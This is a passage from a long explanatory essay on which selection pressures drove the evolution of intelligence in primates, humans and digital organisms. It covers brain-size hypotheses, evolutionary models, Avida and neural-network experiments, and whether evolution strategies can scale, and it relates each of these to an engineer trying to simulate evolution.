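The fourth hypothesis, argued by the palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts, is that swings in climate favoured human ancestors who could adapt to new conditions. If so, larger brains should appear where or when the environment was least stable. Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, matched fossils from the last million years with reconstructed climates. Temperature was a major predictor of body size, but different variables predicted brain size.

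These hypotheses can all be partly true. For example, a young monkey that follows its mother to a fruit tree learns from her where to find food.

### Tests on living primates

In 1992 Dunbar found that the relative size of the neocortex, a brain region involved in learning and memory, was clearly related to group size but not to the share of fruit in the diet. Studies of this kind had used at most 43 species, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*.

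*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 non-human primate species. The analysis controlled for body size and for evolutionary relatedness, since closely related species resemble one another whatever they eat. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, while group size and mating system did not predict brain size.

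However, fruit also contains more energy than leaves, so it may simply fuel a large brain that is useful for some other reason. In TheScienceBreaker's *Food for thought*, a plain-language account of the study, the team accepts that physical and social pressures probably both played a part, because primates often deal with food problems in groups.

Later in 2017, Powell, Isler and Barton ran the same analysis on two collections of field data in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*. Home range, the area an animal regularly uses, appeared in all seven of the best statistical models for the full collections, and group size appeared in two. But when the team cut both collections down to the same species with the same brain measurements, diet mattered in one and home range in the other. Group size had a clear effect only in a small sample of species that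 earlier work on the social brain had used.

Part of the problem is that the analysis gives each species one number, although field data vary widely. Yellow baboon groups in a single study population had from 8 to 44 members, and baboon home ranges vary about a hundredfold in size.

The argument over food and company also concerns only a small share of the variation in brain size. Body size alone accounted for 77% of the variation in one collection and 73% in the other, and adding all five lifestyle variables raised this to 80% and 75%. At least a fifth of the variation remains unexplained.

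Later analyses have mostly moved away from a single winner:

- *Why big brains* found diet in all of its best models for primates, with some support for sociality too.
- Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) gave their conclusion in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*.
- Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses. Sociality went with absolute brain size and with the size of the neocortex, while diet went with brain size relative to the body.
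- Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, combines the two. Brains grew in species that relied on large groups for protection from predators, but they could grow much only if the species also ate more fruit.

Other mammals don't fit the social hypothesis very well. Bears and the weasel family are largely solitary but have large brains for their size. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* found no link between sociality and overall brain size, but did find one between sociality and the relative size of the cerebrum.

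All of this evidence is correlational. Dunbar and Susanne Shultz acknowledge in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution* that the same is true of nearly every study in the field. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve* that the cause could run the other way. Brains that grew for some unrelated reason might have allowed animals to live in larger groups, and adding more species to the comparison won't settle which caused which.

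### What brain size can stand for

Brain size is some indication of ability. Powell and colleagues cite comparisons in which larger-brained species did better on tests of self-control and problem-solving. They also cite experiments in which researchers bred guppies for larger brains, and the large-brained males learned to find a mate more successfully in a spatial task. Of this evidence, the guppy experiments are the closest to the engineer's own method, and they support a link between brain size and at least one kind of learning.

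But brain size is a poor measure of general intelligence. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans. Dividing an animal's brain size by the size expected for its body ranks humans first but creates other errors. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that this measure does not match the relative abilities of capuchin monkeys and gorillas.

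Total brain size also doesn't show changes in individual regions that offset each other. Species active by day tend to have larger visual regions and smaller regions for smell than species active at night, so an animal could change how it processes information without much change in the size of its brain. Different parts of the brain respond to different pressures, and Powell and colleagues consider this a more important reason for caution than the difficulty of separating the effects of home range, diet and daytime activity.

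The comparisons are therefore weak guidance for an engineer. They make it reasonable to include food that takes skill to find in a simulation, but give no good reason to expect that larger groups alone would produce intelligence.

### Modelling the growth of the human brain

Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over four million years. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that most of the increase happened within species, not in jumps between them, and that it sped up in more recent lineages. Nobody can rerun this history, but González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model of it that predicts brain and body size in kilograms. It works roughly like this:

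1. A female's genes determine how she divides the energy for growth among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body at each age.
2. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills.
3. Her skills help her get more energy by solving four kinds of problem: alone against the environment, with a partner against the environment, alone against a rival, or with a partner against another pair.
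4. Evolution settles on the division of energy that leaves the most offspring, given the measured energy costs of brain and body tissue.

ZME Science (2018) reports that the mix of problems that best reproduced modern humans was 60% ecological (an individual alone against the environment), 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals.

These figures are shares of the problems that individuals face, so the 30% for cooperation does not mean that cooperation produced 30% of the human brain. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because an animal can rely on its partner's skills and put less energy into skills of its own. Competition can set off an arms race in brain size, but because brains use so much energy, human-sized brains and bodies are not a stable outcome. With ecological problems alone, the model produces brains and bodies of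 about Neanderthal size.

Besides difficult food, human-sized brains in the model required learning to remain useful as skill increased. If an expert forager gains almost nothing by learning more, there is no reason to grow a bigger brain. The model doesn't include culture, but González-Forero suggests that culture could keep learning useful, because a skilled individual can still learn from what others know.

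This counts against leplen's arms race, though not decisively. The model greatly simplifies social life, leaving out alliances and deception and using one skill level for both finding food and outwitting a rival. Someone who thinks social problems need their own kind of intelligence could fairly object that the model omits it. The result is also fragile, since changing a single parameter can greatly alter the final brain size or make the brain disappear.

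### How a trait can grow without direct selection

The model has a further complication, which requires some background on correlated selection. Suppose females vary in two heritable traits, brain size and the number of eggs they produce late in life. Measure both on a scale where the variance is 1, and suppose that the covariance is 0.5, so that females with more eggs also tend to have larger brains. Biologists' standard equation then gives

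**change in brain size = (variance of brain size × direct selection on brain size) + (covariance × direct selection on egg number)**

Direct selection on a trait is the change in fitness when that trait increases by one unit and the other stays fixed. Suppose each unit of egg number raises fitness by 0.2 and brain size has no direct effect. Brain size still increases by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 units per generation, or one unit in ten generations if the covariance stays the same. Even if each unit of brain size directly lowered fitness by 0.05, brains would grow by 0.05 units per generation, whereas they would shrink without the covariance.

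González-Forero (2024) found this kind of process in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, which extends the model to follow evolution step by step. Fitness in the model depends directly only on the number of ovarian follicles about to release an egg, so there is no direct selection on brain size or skill. Yet adult brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, over a number of steps that he equates to a few million years, because larger brains were correlated with more follicles late in life.

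In the standard theory, such a correlation changes the route a population takes up the fitness landscape, but the population still ends up on a peak. In González-Forero's version, development allows only certain combinations of traits, like a single path across a hillside, and evolution stops at the highest point on that path, which may be far from the peak. Changing how animals develop can therefore change the outcome even when the landscape stays the same. He obtained brain and body sizes close to those of seven hominin species by changing the mix of problems, the returns to learning and how partners' skills combine, without changing which trait was under direct selection.

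González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in this model a by-product of selection for fertility. That is correct under their definition, but it understates how useful the brain is. In the model, a larger brain supports more skill, skill brings in more energy, and the extra energy can grow more follicles. González-Forero also calculates a total effect that includes these indirect routes. At the start, it favours larger brains at every age, which many people would call selection for a useful brain.

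The distinction matters in a simulation. If brains grow because they help animals eat, the engineer has to keep food hard to get, even though fitness depends directly only on the number of eggs. If the same gene merely happened to increase both brain size and the number of eggs, brains would grow even when food was easy to get, but the extra tissue might not make the animals more intelligent.

The 2024 model is highly simplified. Its population consists only of females, which reproduce by cloning and have the same chance of survival at every age. The outcome also depends on the starting genes, as a population that began with different ones evolved no brain at all under the conditions that had produced human-sized brains. González-Forero says the model shows why human brain size *could* have evolved, not why it did. An earlier study concluded that direct selection on brain size must have been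 responsible, but it assumed that selection on other traits didn't matter.

### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Intelligence has also evolved more or less independently in several lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved extensive nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a captive crow named Betty who, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools and pass on ways of using them. Elephants use tools and have some sense of number, and were judged comparable to the non-human great apes in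 one review.

These animals faced very different conditions. Apes, crows and elephants mostly live long lives among companions. Most octopuses live alone on the seabed, die within a few years and never meet their parents. Complex learning and tool use therefore don't require a large group, teachers or a long childhood. The octopus is also some evidence against Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that deadly environments make intelligence less valuable because animals that die young have little time to use what they learn. Many kinds of simulated world could probably produce abilities at this level.

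It is much less clear whether as wide a range of selection pressures could produce human-level intelligence, which evolved only once. Humans may have prevented it from evolving again by occupying the niche first, and we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it evolved at least once. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an octopus or a crow might have a kind of brain that can't scale up, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards doing anything else. And all of these animals inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, so their intelligence doesn't show that evolution would easily produce a nervous system from nothing.

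The octopus is a particularly doubtful guide to the later stages of the evolution of intelligence, because it lives briefly and passes on little of what it learns. In González-Forero's model, human-sized brains evolve only if learning remains worthwhile for individuals who already know a lot. It is hard to see how that could happen in an animal that has to discover everything for itself.

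## Which selection pressures an engineer can remove

Biologists can't give an engineer an agreed list of the pressures that made animals intelligent. The engineer could instead start with everything natural selection did and cross out the waste. Shulman and Bostrom list these inefficiencies:

- **Cell chemistry.** Evolution had to invent the molecules that supply cells with energy, which may have used up a large part of all the selection in Earth's history. Computers run on electricity.
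- **The costs of brains.** A more intelligent animal may need more food and take longer to mature, and these costs can outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour.
- **Deadly surroundings.** An animal that will probably die young has little time to use what it learns.
- **Unrelated contests.** Much selection goes into traits that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as the race between parasites and immune systems.
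- **Wasted mutations.** Nature keeps repeating mutations that have always been lethal.
- **Local optima.** A population can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, where an engineer would notice the problem and get around it.

A program can tie reproduction directly to a test, as torekp suggested in the reading group. It can also discard most of its population every generation, which would endanger a natural species.

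Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid the inefficiencies on their list fairly easily, but they admit that this could reduce the computation by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The full replay of evolution takes 3 × 10^44 FLOP with their very simple neuron model. A reduction of five orders of magnitude would leave it about three trillion times larger than today's largest training run, while a single RTX 4090 could finish it in about four days if the reduction were twenty-five.

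Some selection pressures on the list only built the substrate that intelligence runs on, and others only slow the search. A few may shape the kind of intelligence that evolves, so removing them could change the result.

### Building the substrate

Cell chemistry is the safest item to remove, because a simulated neuron doesn't need a working metabolism. But removing it doesn't lower the published estimate, which counts only neurons and so already leaves out the billions of years before nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom also note Eric Baum's argument that some of the relevant progress came before brains, because the organisation of the genome became a useful representation for evolution to work with. If Baum is right, the engineer can skip the chemistry but still has to supply a good encoding.

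An engineer can also remove selection on the machinery of reproduction. A simulation can copy a file instead of growing an egg, and intelligence doesn't seem to depend on the difference. It is less clear that an engineer can remove the need to find and compete for a mate, since this may have been one of the social problems that favoured larger brains.

### Slowing the search

A short life reduces the benefit of learning. In the ten-round food game, the learner spent four rounds exploring and still collected 80% of the food. It would collect 98% in a hundred-round life but only half in a four-round life, which is what the rover that always turns left averages across the three environments.

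Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this trade-off mathematically and in networks trained to learn. Training produced either a learner or hard-coded behaviour, depending on the agent's lifetime, the difficulty of the task and how uncertain the environment was. Hard-coded behaviour could be best even where adapting would have been very useful, because the agent couldn't adapt soon enough to benefit. This supports removing deadly surroundings. It also means that the saving conflicts with Christiano's one-hour tests, which will favour hard-coded behaviour unless the agent can learn something useful within the hour.

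Slow maturation is a related drawback. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023) notes that, in both artificial organisms and animals, learning is often beneficial only if there is a resource-intensive nurturing period. An engineer can protect young agents by ignoring their early mistakes, but simulating their childhood still takes computation.

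Ageing may also have some benefit. *Evolvable Soma Theory of Ageing* (2025) presents simulations in which genes can take effect at different ages, and argues that late life works as a trial period in which new variants carry less risk. The evidence comes only from simulations, and an engineer could get a similar benefit by testing risky variants on spare copies.

An engineer can safely screen out lethal mutations, since a dead organism leaves no descendants to build on them. But screening out every harmful mutation can limit how fit a population becomes. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) compared populations of digital organisms that had all harmful mutations removed with unrestricted ones. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness, because some harmful mutations were stepping stones, like the one that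 broke NAND just before EQU appeared in Avida. Covert adds that such cases are extremely rare and that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will prove useful.

Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, found something similar in simulated RNA molecules. Initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones without holding back progress, partly because they became beneficial while spreading. An engineer who uses similarities between mutations to predict their effects should therefore screen out only those almost certain to be lethal.

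An engineer can also correct an inefficient mutation rate directly. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* explains that harmful mutations reduce fitness immediately, whereas the benefits of adaptation come later. When the fitness landscape has many peaks, selection therefore doesn't settle on the rate that would be best in the long run.

Local optima also slow the search, but getting around them is harder than Shulman and Bostrom suggest. An engineer can easily see that a population has stopped improving, but the mazes and the Picbreeder skull show that it is hard to know which way out of a local optimum leads to the goal.

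Selection for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as disease resistance, slows the search because it leaves less selection for intelligence. If 99% of the information a population gains each generation concerned such traits, removing those pressures would speed up the evolution of intelligence at most a hundredfold. That speedup would be useful, but two orders of magnitude is far short of twenty-five.

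### The argument for keeping a pressure

Selection on one trait can change another, as in González-Forero's model, where selection for fertility enlarged the brain. A pressure that seems unrelated to intelligence might reward intermediate traits that lead to it, keep the population varied, or favour compact brains that are easy to modify. An engineer who removed the pressure to save computation would lose any such benefits, and might not notice, since the agents would probably keep improving for a while.

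The other side replies that an engineer who understands how a pressure helps can get the same effect with less computation. Suppose rovers have batteries that drain, and this favours small controllers. The engineer could remove the battery and instead deduct a tenth of a pellet from a rover's score for each connection in its controller. The two sides disagree mainly about how often anyone will understand a pressure well enough to replace it.

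Parasites and the energy costs of brains are the two items on the list that researchers have tested most directly for such effects.

### Evolving with and without parasites

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues added parasites to Avida. Hosts had to perform at least one of the nine logic functions to get the resources to copy themselves, but got no extra reward for harder ones. A parasite, also a small program, could infect a host if both performed the same function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. The first hosts and parasites could perform only NOT.

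The team ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. EQU, the hardest function, evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. The team also measured each host's complexity as the minimum number of nands needed for its hardest function. Average complexity rose in both groups, but much faster and further with parasites. Random drift would produce the small rise seen without them, since hosts that started with the simplest function could only become more complex.

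An ordinary arms race doesn't explain the difference, because a complex function gives no special protection. Any parasite that performs it can infect the host. Zaman and colleagues propose this explanation instead:

1. Parasites that share the hosts' usual function spread.
2. Hosts that switch to another function escape.
3. Parasites acquire the new function but keep the old one. Many end up with four or five.
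4. Hosts can't safely return to a function they have abandoned, so they need one that is new to the parasites. The easy functions run out first.

The parasite population thus keeps a kind of memory of earlier hosts. The team tested this explanation by changing how the parasites behaved.

| Parasites | Complexity of hosts |
|---|---|
| None | Lowest |
| Evolving throughout | Highest |
| Removed halfway through | In between |
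| Frozen in the mix of types from halfway through an earlier run | In between |
| Changing as they had in an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | In between |
| One at a time: a host that resists the latest parasite, then a parasite that can infect that host, and so on | About the same as with none |

The one-at-a-time result is good evidence for the memory explanation, because keeping only one parasite at each step removed the variety that carried the memory. The frozen parasites show that a fixed, varied set of opponents provides some of the benefit, but less than parasites that can respond. The replayed parasites are weaker evidence that responding matters. Hosts drove them extinct in 30 runs, compared with 12 when parasites were evolving, so some of the shortfall may be due to missing parasites. Parasites went extinct in only three of the 49 frozen runs.

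Parasites also made the hosts' genomes easier to adapt. Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller but still clear among hosts that performed the same functions. Lehman and Stanley (2013) argue in *Evolvability Is Inevitable* that this kind of flexibility can increase without any pressure to adapt, because lineages that change easily end up spread across more of the possible forms. That may happen too, but the hosts without parasites had just as much time and developed much less of it.

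An engineer who had left out the parasites as irrelevant would therefore not have evolved EQU. But Lenski and colleagues had evolved it without parasites by giving larger rewards for harder functions, so a reward table can also produce EQU, though the set-ups differ too much to compare their success rates. To write that table, however, someone has to know which functions are harder, and the parasites worked without that knowledge.

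An engineer might be able to replace the parasites with a rule that takes less compute. The rule would reduce the reward for any function that earlier hosts had used, much as novelty search keeps an archive of earlier behaviours. This would imitate the parasites' memory without the risk that they die out. Zaman and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so we don't know whether it would work as well as parasites that respond to their hosts.

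The experiment also doesn't show that natural parasites made animals intelligent. The parasites in the experiment attacked the same ability that the team was measuring. Natural immune systems fight infections with cells and molecules, so an arms race between parasites and hosts could make immune systems very complex and leave brains unchanged. Most hosts in the experiment also evolved to perform just one function, while the parasites became generalists. Shulman and Bostrom may well be right that a simulation can leave out disease. The result gives more support to including rivals that exploit whatever an agent does to get food than to including disease.

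### Putting a cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether selecting for less wiring affects what kind of network evolves. They used the eight-pixel retina task, with "left and right" as the goal. In 50 runs, they selected networks only for correct answers. In another 50, they also selected for less wiring, measured by the squared lengths of all connections. Wiring length affected a quarter of the selection decisions, so correct answers still mattered more. Each run had 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations.

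The modularity score in the table is higher when more of a network's connections fall within separate clusters than expected by chance. For the last two rows, the team took networks with perfect scores and switched the goal between "both sides" and "either side".

| Median result, except where a share of runs is given | Correct answers only | Correct answers and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
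| Modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Networks that answer perfectly can be tangled or modular, so selecting only for correct answers doesn't favor either kind. Penalizing connections favors modular networks, because the perfect networks with the least wiring are modular. Modular networks are also easier to adapt, since a mutation in one module is less likely to damage another.

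Selection against connections was essential. Replacing the cost with a random number didn't have the same effect. Making mutations ten times as likely to delete a connection as to add one didn't either, and it didn't even reduce the number of connections. The cost also worked with a fixed goal, and combining it with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues later found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that a connection cost also leads networks to build larger modules out of smaller ones. This hierarchy helped the networks adapt to new environments even after the team controlled for modularity.

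Shulman and Bostrom describe the energy that intelligence requires as a hindrance to its evolution. That can be true of brain size, but in this experiment, removing the penalty on connections made the networks worse at the task and much slower to adapt. The experiment also strongly supports the reply, because the team got the benefit without simulating food or metabolism. They only added up the lengths of the connections, which takes almost no computation. An engineer would want a similar penalty anyway, since every extra connection takes computation to simulate.

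It took a long time to understand the pressure well enough to do this, though. Clune and colleagues trace the idea that wiring costs make brains modular to an 1899 work by the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, and say nobody had tested it in an evolving system before.

The networks had at most 23 nodes, and the task divided neatly into left and right parts. The new goals reused those two parts, so the rapid adaptation doesn't show that a connection cost would help with an unrelated problem.

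### Learning without forgetting

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tried the connection cost on networks that learn during their lives. Each network lived through three simulated years, each with a summer and then a winter, and had to learn which of each season's four foods were poisonous. Between lifetimes, the researchers changed which foods were poisonous, as with the food-and-poison networks. A network could do well only if it remembered the summer foods through the winter. Artificial networks often fail at this because learning something new changes the connections that stored something old.

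Across 100 runs of each version, the median score was 0.94 with a connection cost and 0.78 without one. A network that ate everything would have scored 0.5. When Ellefsen and colleagues erased all learning at the end of each season, both versions scored 0.91, so the connection cost seems to have helped mainly by reducing forgetting. Whether modularity caused that reduction is less clear, because the networks evolved with the connection cost also had fewer than half as many connections, and Ellefsen and colleagues accept that this alone might reduce forgetting.

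Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, supplied the benefit by hand. They placed two sources of a simulated chemical at opposite ends of the network. One switched on learning nearby in summer and the other in winter, so each season changed a different set of connections. They tested the final networks in 80 new lifetimes and counted how often a network responded correctly to both seasons' foods at the end of a season. The highest count that learning could produce was 400. The median was 395 with the chemical alone, 381 with the chemical and a connection cost, and 84 without the chemical. All 84 came from lifetimes in which the two seasons happened to have the same rule.

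This is the clearest case of an engineer replacing a pressure with something better. With the chemical, the networks no longer needed a connection cost. But Velez and Clune knew in advance that the task had two parts, and they designed both the task and the chemical to fit the solution they expected. They had also made the task easier than the 2015 version. In preliminary experiments, evolution had trouble placing the chemical's sources.

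All of these tasks have parts that a person can name, such as NAND operations, the two sides of a retina or the two seasons, so it is unusually easy to replace a natural pressure with a rule. An engineer trying to evolve general intelligence would more often have to keep a pressure without knowing what it does, or remove it and see what happens.

### Removing pressures one at a time and in pairs

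An engineer could find out which pressures matter with a series of ablations:

1. Build a baseline world that contains all the pressures under suspicion, such as parasites, energy costs, early death and rivals.
2. Remove one pressure and keep everything else the same.
3. Give both versions the same total FLOP. If removing parasites frees a tenth of the computation, spend it on a larger population or more generations.
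4. Repeat each version many times from different random starting populations.
5. Test the evolved agents on tasks that none of their ancestors faced, in a world without any of the pressures being tested.
6. Repeat the procedure with pairs of pressures removed.

Holding computation fixed matters because a pressure can help, but less than spending the same computation another way. Testing on new tasks matters because agents that evolved with parasites will obviously be better at avoiding parasites. Neither of the main experiments quite meets this standard. Zaman and colleagues measured how complex the hosts' functions were, and Clune and colleagues changed the goal only to a new combination of the same parts.

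Pairs are necessary because two features can depend on each other. Ellefsen and colleagues also ran their experiment without neuromodulation, which lets a network switch learning on and off in particular connections. Neuromodulation is a feature of the networks, not a selection pressure, but the experiment illustrates this kind of dependence.

| Median score | With connection cost | Without connection cost |
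|---|---|---|
| With neuromodulation | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Without neuromodulation | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Removing the cost lowers the score by 0.16 if the networks have neuromodulation but by only 0.02 if they don't. An engineer who had already removed neuromodulation would conclude that the cost was hardly worth keeping. The engineer can measure the dependence like this:

**interaction = loss from removing both − (loss from removing A + loss from removing B)**

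Here it is 0.24 − (0.16 + 0.22) = −0.14. A negative result means that the two features work better together than separately.

A positive result means that either feature can partly substitute for the other, which is more dangerous for an engineer who removes one at a time. This could happen in Avida, where EQU evolved with either graded rewards or parasites alone, but never in the 50 populations that had neither. In a world that had both, removing either one might look harmless, and an engineer who then removed both would get no EQU.

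Which selection pressures an engineer can remove can also depend on how harsh the world is. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-copying programs could steal energy from one another. In mild conditions, cooperation survived whether programs interacted only with neighbours or with the whole population. In harsh conditions, programs had to interact locally to survive. An engineer who tested only mild conditions could wrongly conclude that the layout of the world didn't matter for survival.

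Testing pressures in pairs quickly increases the number of runs. Testing eight pressures takes one baseline, eight single removals and 28 paired removals, or 37 versions of the simulation. Running each version 50 times makes 1,850 runs. If each run takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the earlier estimate for a thousand generations of agents with honeybee-sized brains, the series would take about 37 times as much computation as today's largest training run. Ten runs of each version would reduce this to about seven times, but small effects would be easier to miss. The engineer could do far more runs with smaller brains, but might then miss pressures that matter only in larger ones.

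## Whether the limit lies elsewhere: encoding, variation and luck

Ablations of this kind change only the world, so they can't show whether something other than the fitness function is limiting evolution. The genome might describe brains in a way that mutation can rarely improve. Random mutation might be too inefficient for large brains under any encoding. Or human intelligence might have needed so much luck that most simulations would fail even with an ideal fitness function.

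### When the encoding blocks improvement

Suppose a rover's controller has 100 possible connections, each either on or off, and one pattern of them makes an ideal rover. The engineer scores each rover by how many of its connections match that pattern. Nobody would have such a score in practice, since it requires knowing the answer, but it is about as helpful as a fitness function can be. It rewards every step and has no dead ends. The engineer starts with a random rover that has 50 connections right, and tries two encodings:

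- **One gene per connection.** The engineer makes one random mutation at a time and keeps it if the score rises. All 100 connections are right after about 450 mutations on average.
- **An encrypted genome.** A cipher turns the genome into the pattern of connections, so changing any gene flips about half of them unpredictably. An offspring is then no better than a random guess, however good its parent was. After a billion mutations, the best rover would have only about 79 connections right.

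Both encodings can describe the ideal rover, and both runs use the same fitness function. No change to that function would make the encrypted run succeed, so its bottleneck is the encoding.

In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) define evolvability as the ability of random variations to sometimes produce improvement, and argue that it depends critically on the encoding. They illustrate this with two early attempts to evolve computer programs. In 1959 Friedberg mutated the code of programs directly, but this effectively randomised what the programs did. In 1992 Koza stored programs as trees and swapped branches between them. Each branch is a complete calculation, so a program usually still makes sense after a swap, and Koza's programs evolved to do complex tasks. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the tasks differed and Koza had far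 better computers, but the explanation is convincing.

Animals seem to have a good encoding. Biologists have made flies grow extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae by switching on a single gene, *eyeless*, in the wrong place. The eyes had all their parts and responded to light. Wagner and Altenberg call such an encoding modular, because each gene mostly affects traits that serve the same function, so a mutation can move or improve an eye without damaging a leg.

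Evolution may have produced this encoding as well as the animals. A mutation can change the effects of other genes, and new genes can appear, so the rules that turn genomes into bodies are heritable too. Wagner and Altenberg reviewed several models of how selection might favour modular rules, but thought too little was known to judge them. In a later model of evolving networks, Draghi and Wagner (2009) found that evolvability can evolve under a broad range of conditions. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017) found in *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* that complexity can both help and constrain further evolution.

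An engineer can design the encoding, search for one automatically, or let it evolve. Clune pointed out in 2019 that automated search had found the best network architecture of its day for a standard image-recognition test. That is one reason to expect encodings to be easier to automate than environments.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The fitness function can also affect how evolvable a population becomes. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took the network that draws the Picbreeder skull, rearranged it into regular layers, replaced its connection strengths with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull again. The new picture looks identical to the original.

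The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, the picture becomes left-right symmetrical in an early layer and stays that way, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network produces this symmetry only in its final layer and builds the skull from unrelated patterns.

The team then varied one connection strength at a time. In the evolved network, some of these changes opened the mouth or made the skull wink, but in the trained network they produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's problem a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces and mixes those pieces up with unrelated ones.

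A fitness function that compares pictures would give both networks the top score, although only one is a promising parent. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two networks can match on everything an observer sees and still respond differently when someone intervenes in them.

It is unclear what caused the difference, because the evolved network grew gradually under the choices of human visitors, while the trained network had a fixed layout and a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper about a toy problem, and don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better in general. They expect to find the same fault in evolutionary algorithms that aim at a single target. This is consistent with Woolley and Stanley's attempts to re-evolve Picbreeder images, which produced bloated networks.

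The team suspects that large language models have this problem too. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it did not use the same method for both. This example is weaker evidence than the skull, and the team accepts that such signs become subtle or disappear in larger models.

If the hypothesis is right, some limits that look like faults in the encoding come from the fitness function. A population that has always been selected on one fixed score may have genomes that are hard to improve when the score changes. An engineer who then switched to a better fitness function and saw no progress could wrongly conclude that the fitness function had never mattered.

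### Why random mutation struggles with large networks

Even with a good encoding, a random change to a large network is unlikely to be useful. Evolution strategies show how the difficulty grows. These algorithms usually keep one network and improve it like this:

1. Make many copies of the network, each with a small random change to every parameter.
2. Score each copy.
3. Average the random changes, giving more weight to those that scored well.
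4. Move the original network a small step in the direction of that average, and repeat.

The average is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. It is right on average, but each random change affects every parameter at once, so most of what it contributes is noise. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the size of the error when the score changes roughly in proportion to the mutation:

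**expected squared error = (d + 1) / N × squared length of the gradient**

Here d is the number of parameters and N is the number of random directions tried per update. Bringing the error down to the size of the gradient takes 11 directions for a rover with ten parameters and about 17 million for a single language-model layer with 4,096 × 4,096 connections. Backpropagation finds the gradient with about as much computation as three trials.

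Mutations also have to get smaller as networks grow, because small changes to many parameters add up to a large change overall. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that an evolution strategy reliably follows the gradient only if the change to each parameter shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. With larger changes, the update can grow without limit even on some smooth fitness landscapes. According to *Genotypic Complexity of Fisher's Geometric Model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2017), the biologist Ronald Fisher similarly concluded that complex adaptations in organisms must come in small steps because each mutation affects many traits.

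Sarkar and colleagues built an evolution strategy called EGGROLL. An ordinary mutation of that 4,096 × 4,096 layer needs 17 million random numbers for every copy. EGGROLL can instead multiply one random column by one random row, which needs 8,192. All the copies share the original network, so a graphics processor can test them together. This makes training about a hundred times faster for networks with a billion parameters. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that these simpler mutations raise the expected squared error by only 0.098% for a layer of this size.

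The results depend heavily on whether the network already knows something:

- **Training from scratch.** EGGROLL trained a small language model with up to 1,048,576 mutants per update. It predicted text slightly better than a Transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better), but it needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two did much worse.
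- **Improving a trained model.** On a number puzzle, EGGROLL took a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for a standard reinforcement-learning method on the same hardware for the same time. It also raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 13% to 30% on a mathematics competition.

The penalty of 180 is smaller than one might expect from the error formula, but the comparison is rough because the evolved model used a different architecture and whole-number arithmetic, and its competitor was trained with a basic version of gradient descent. The team also reused the same small batches of text across its huge population, so the method is mainly a way to get more from limited data by using more computation.

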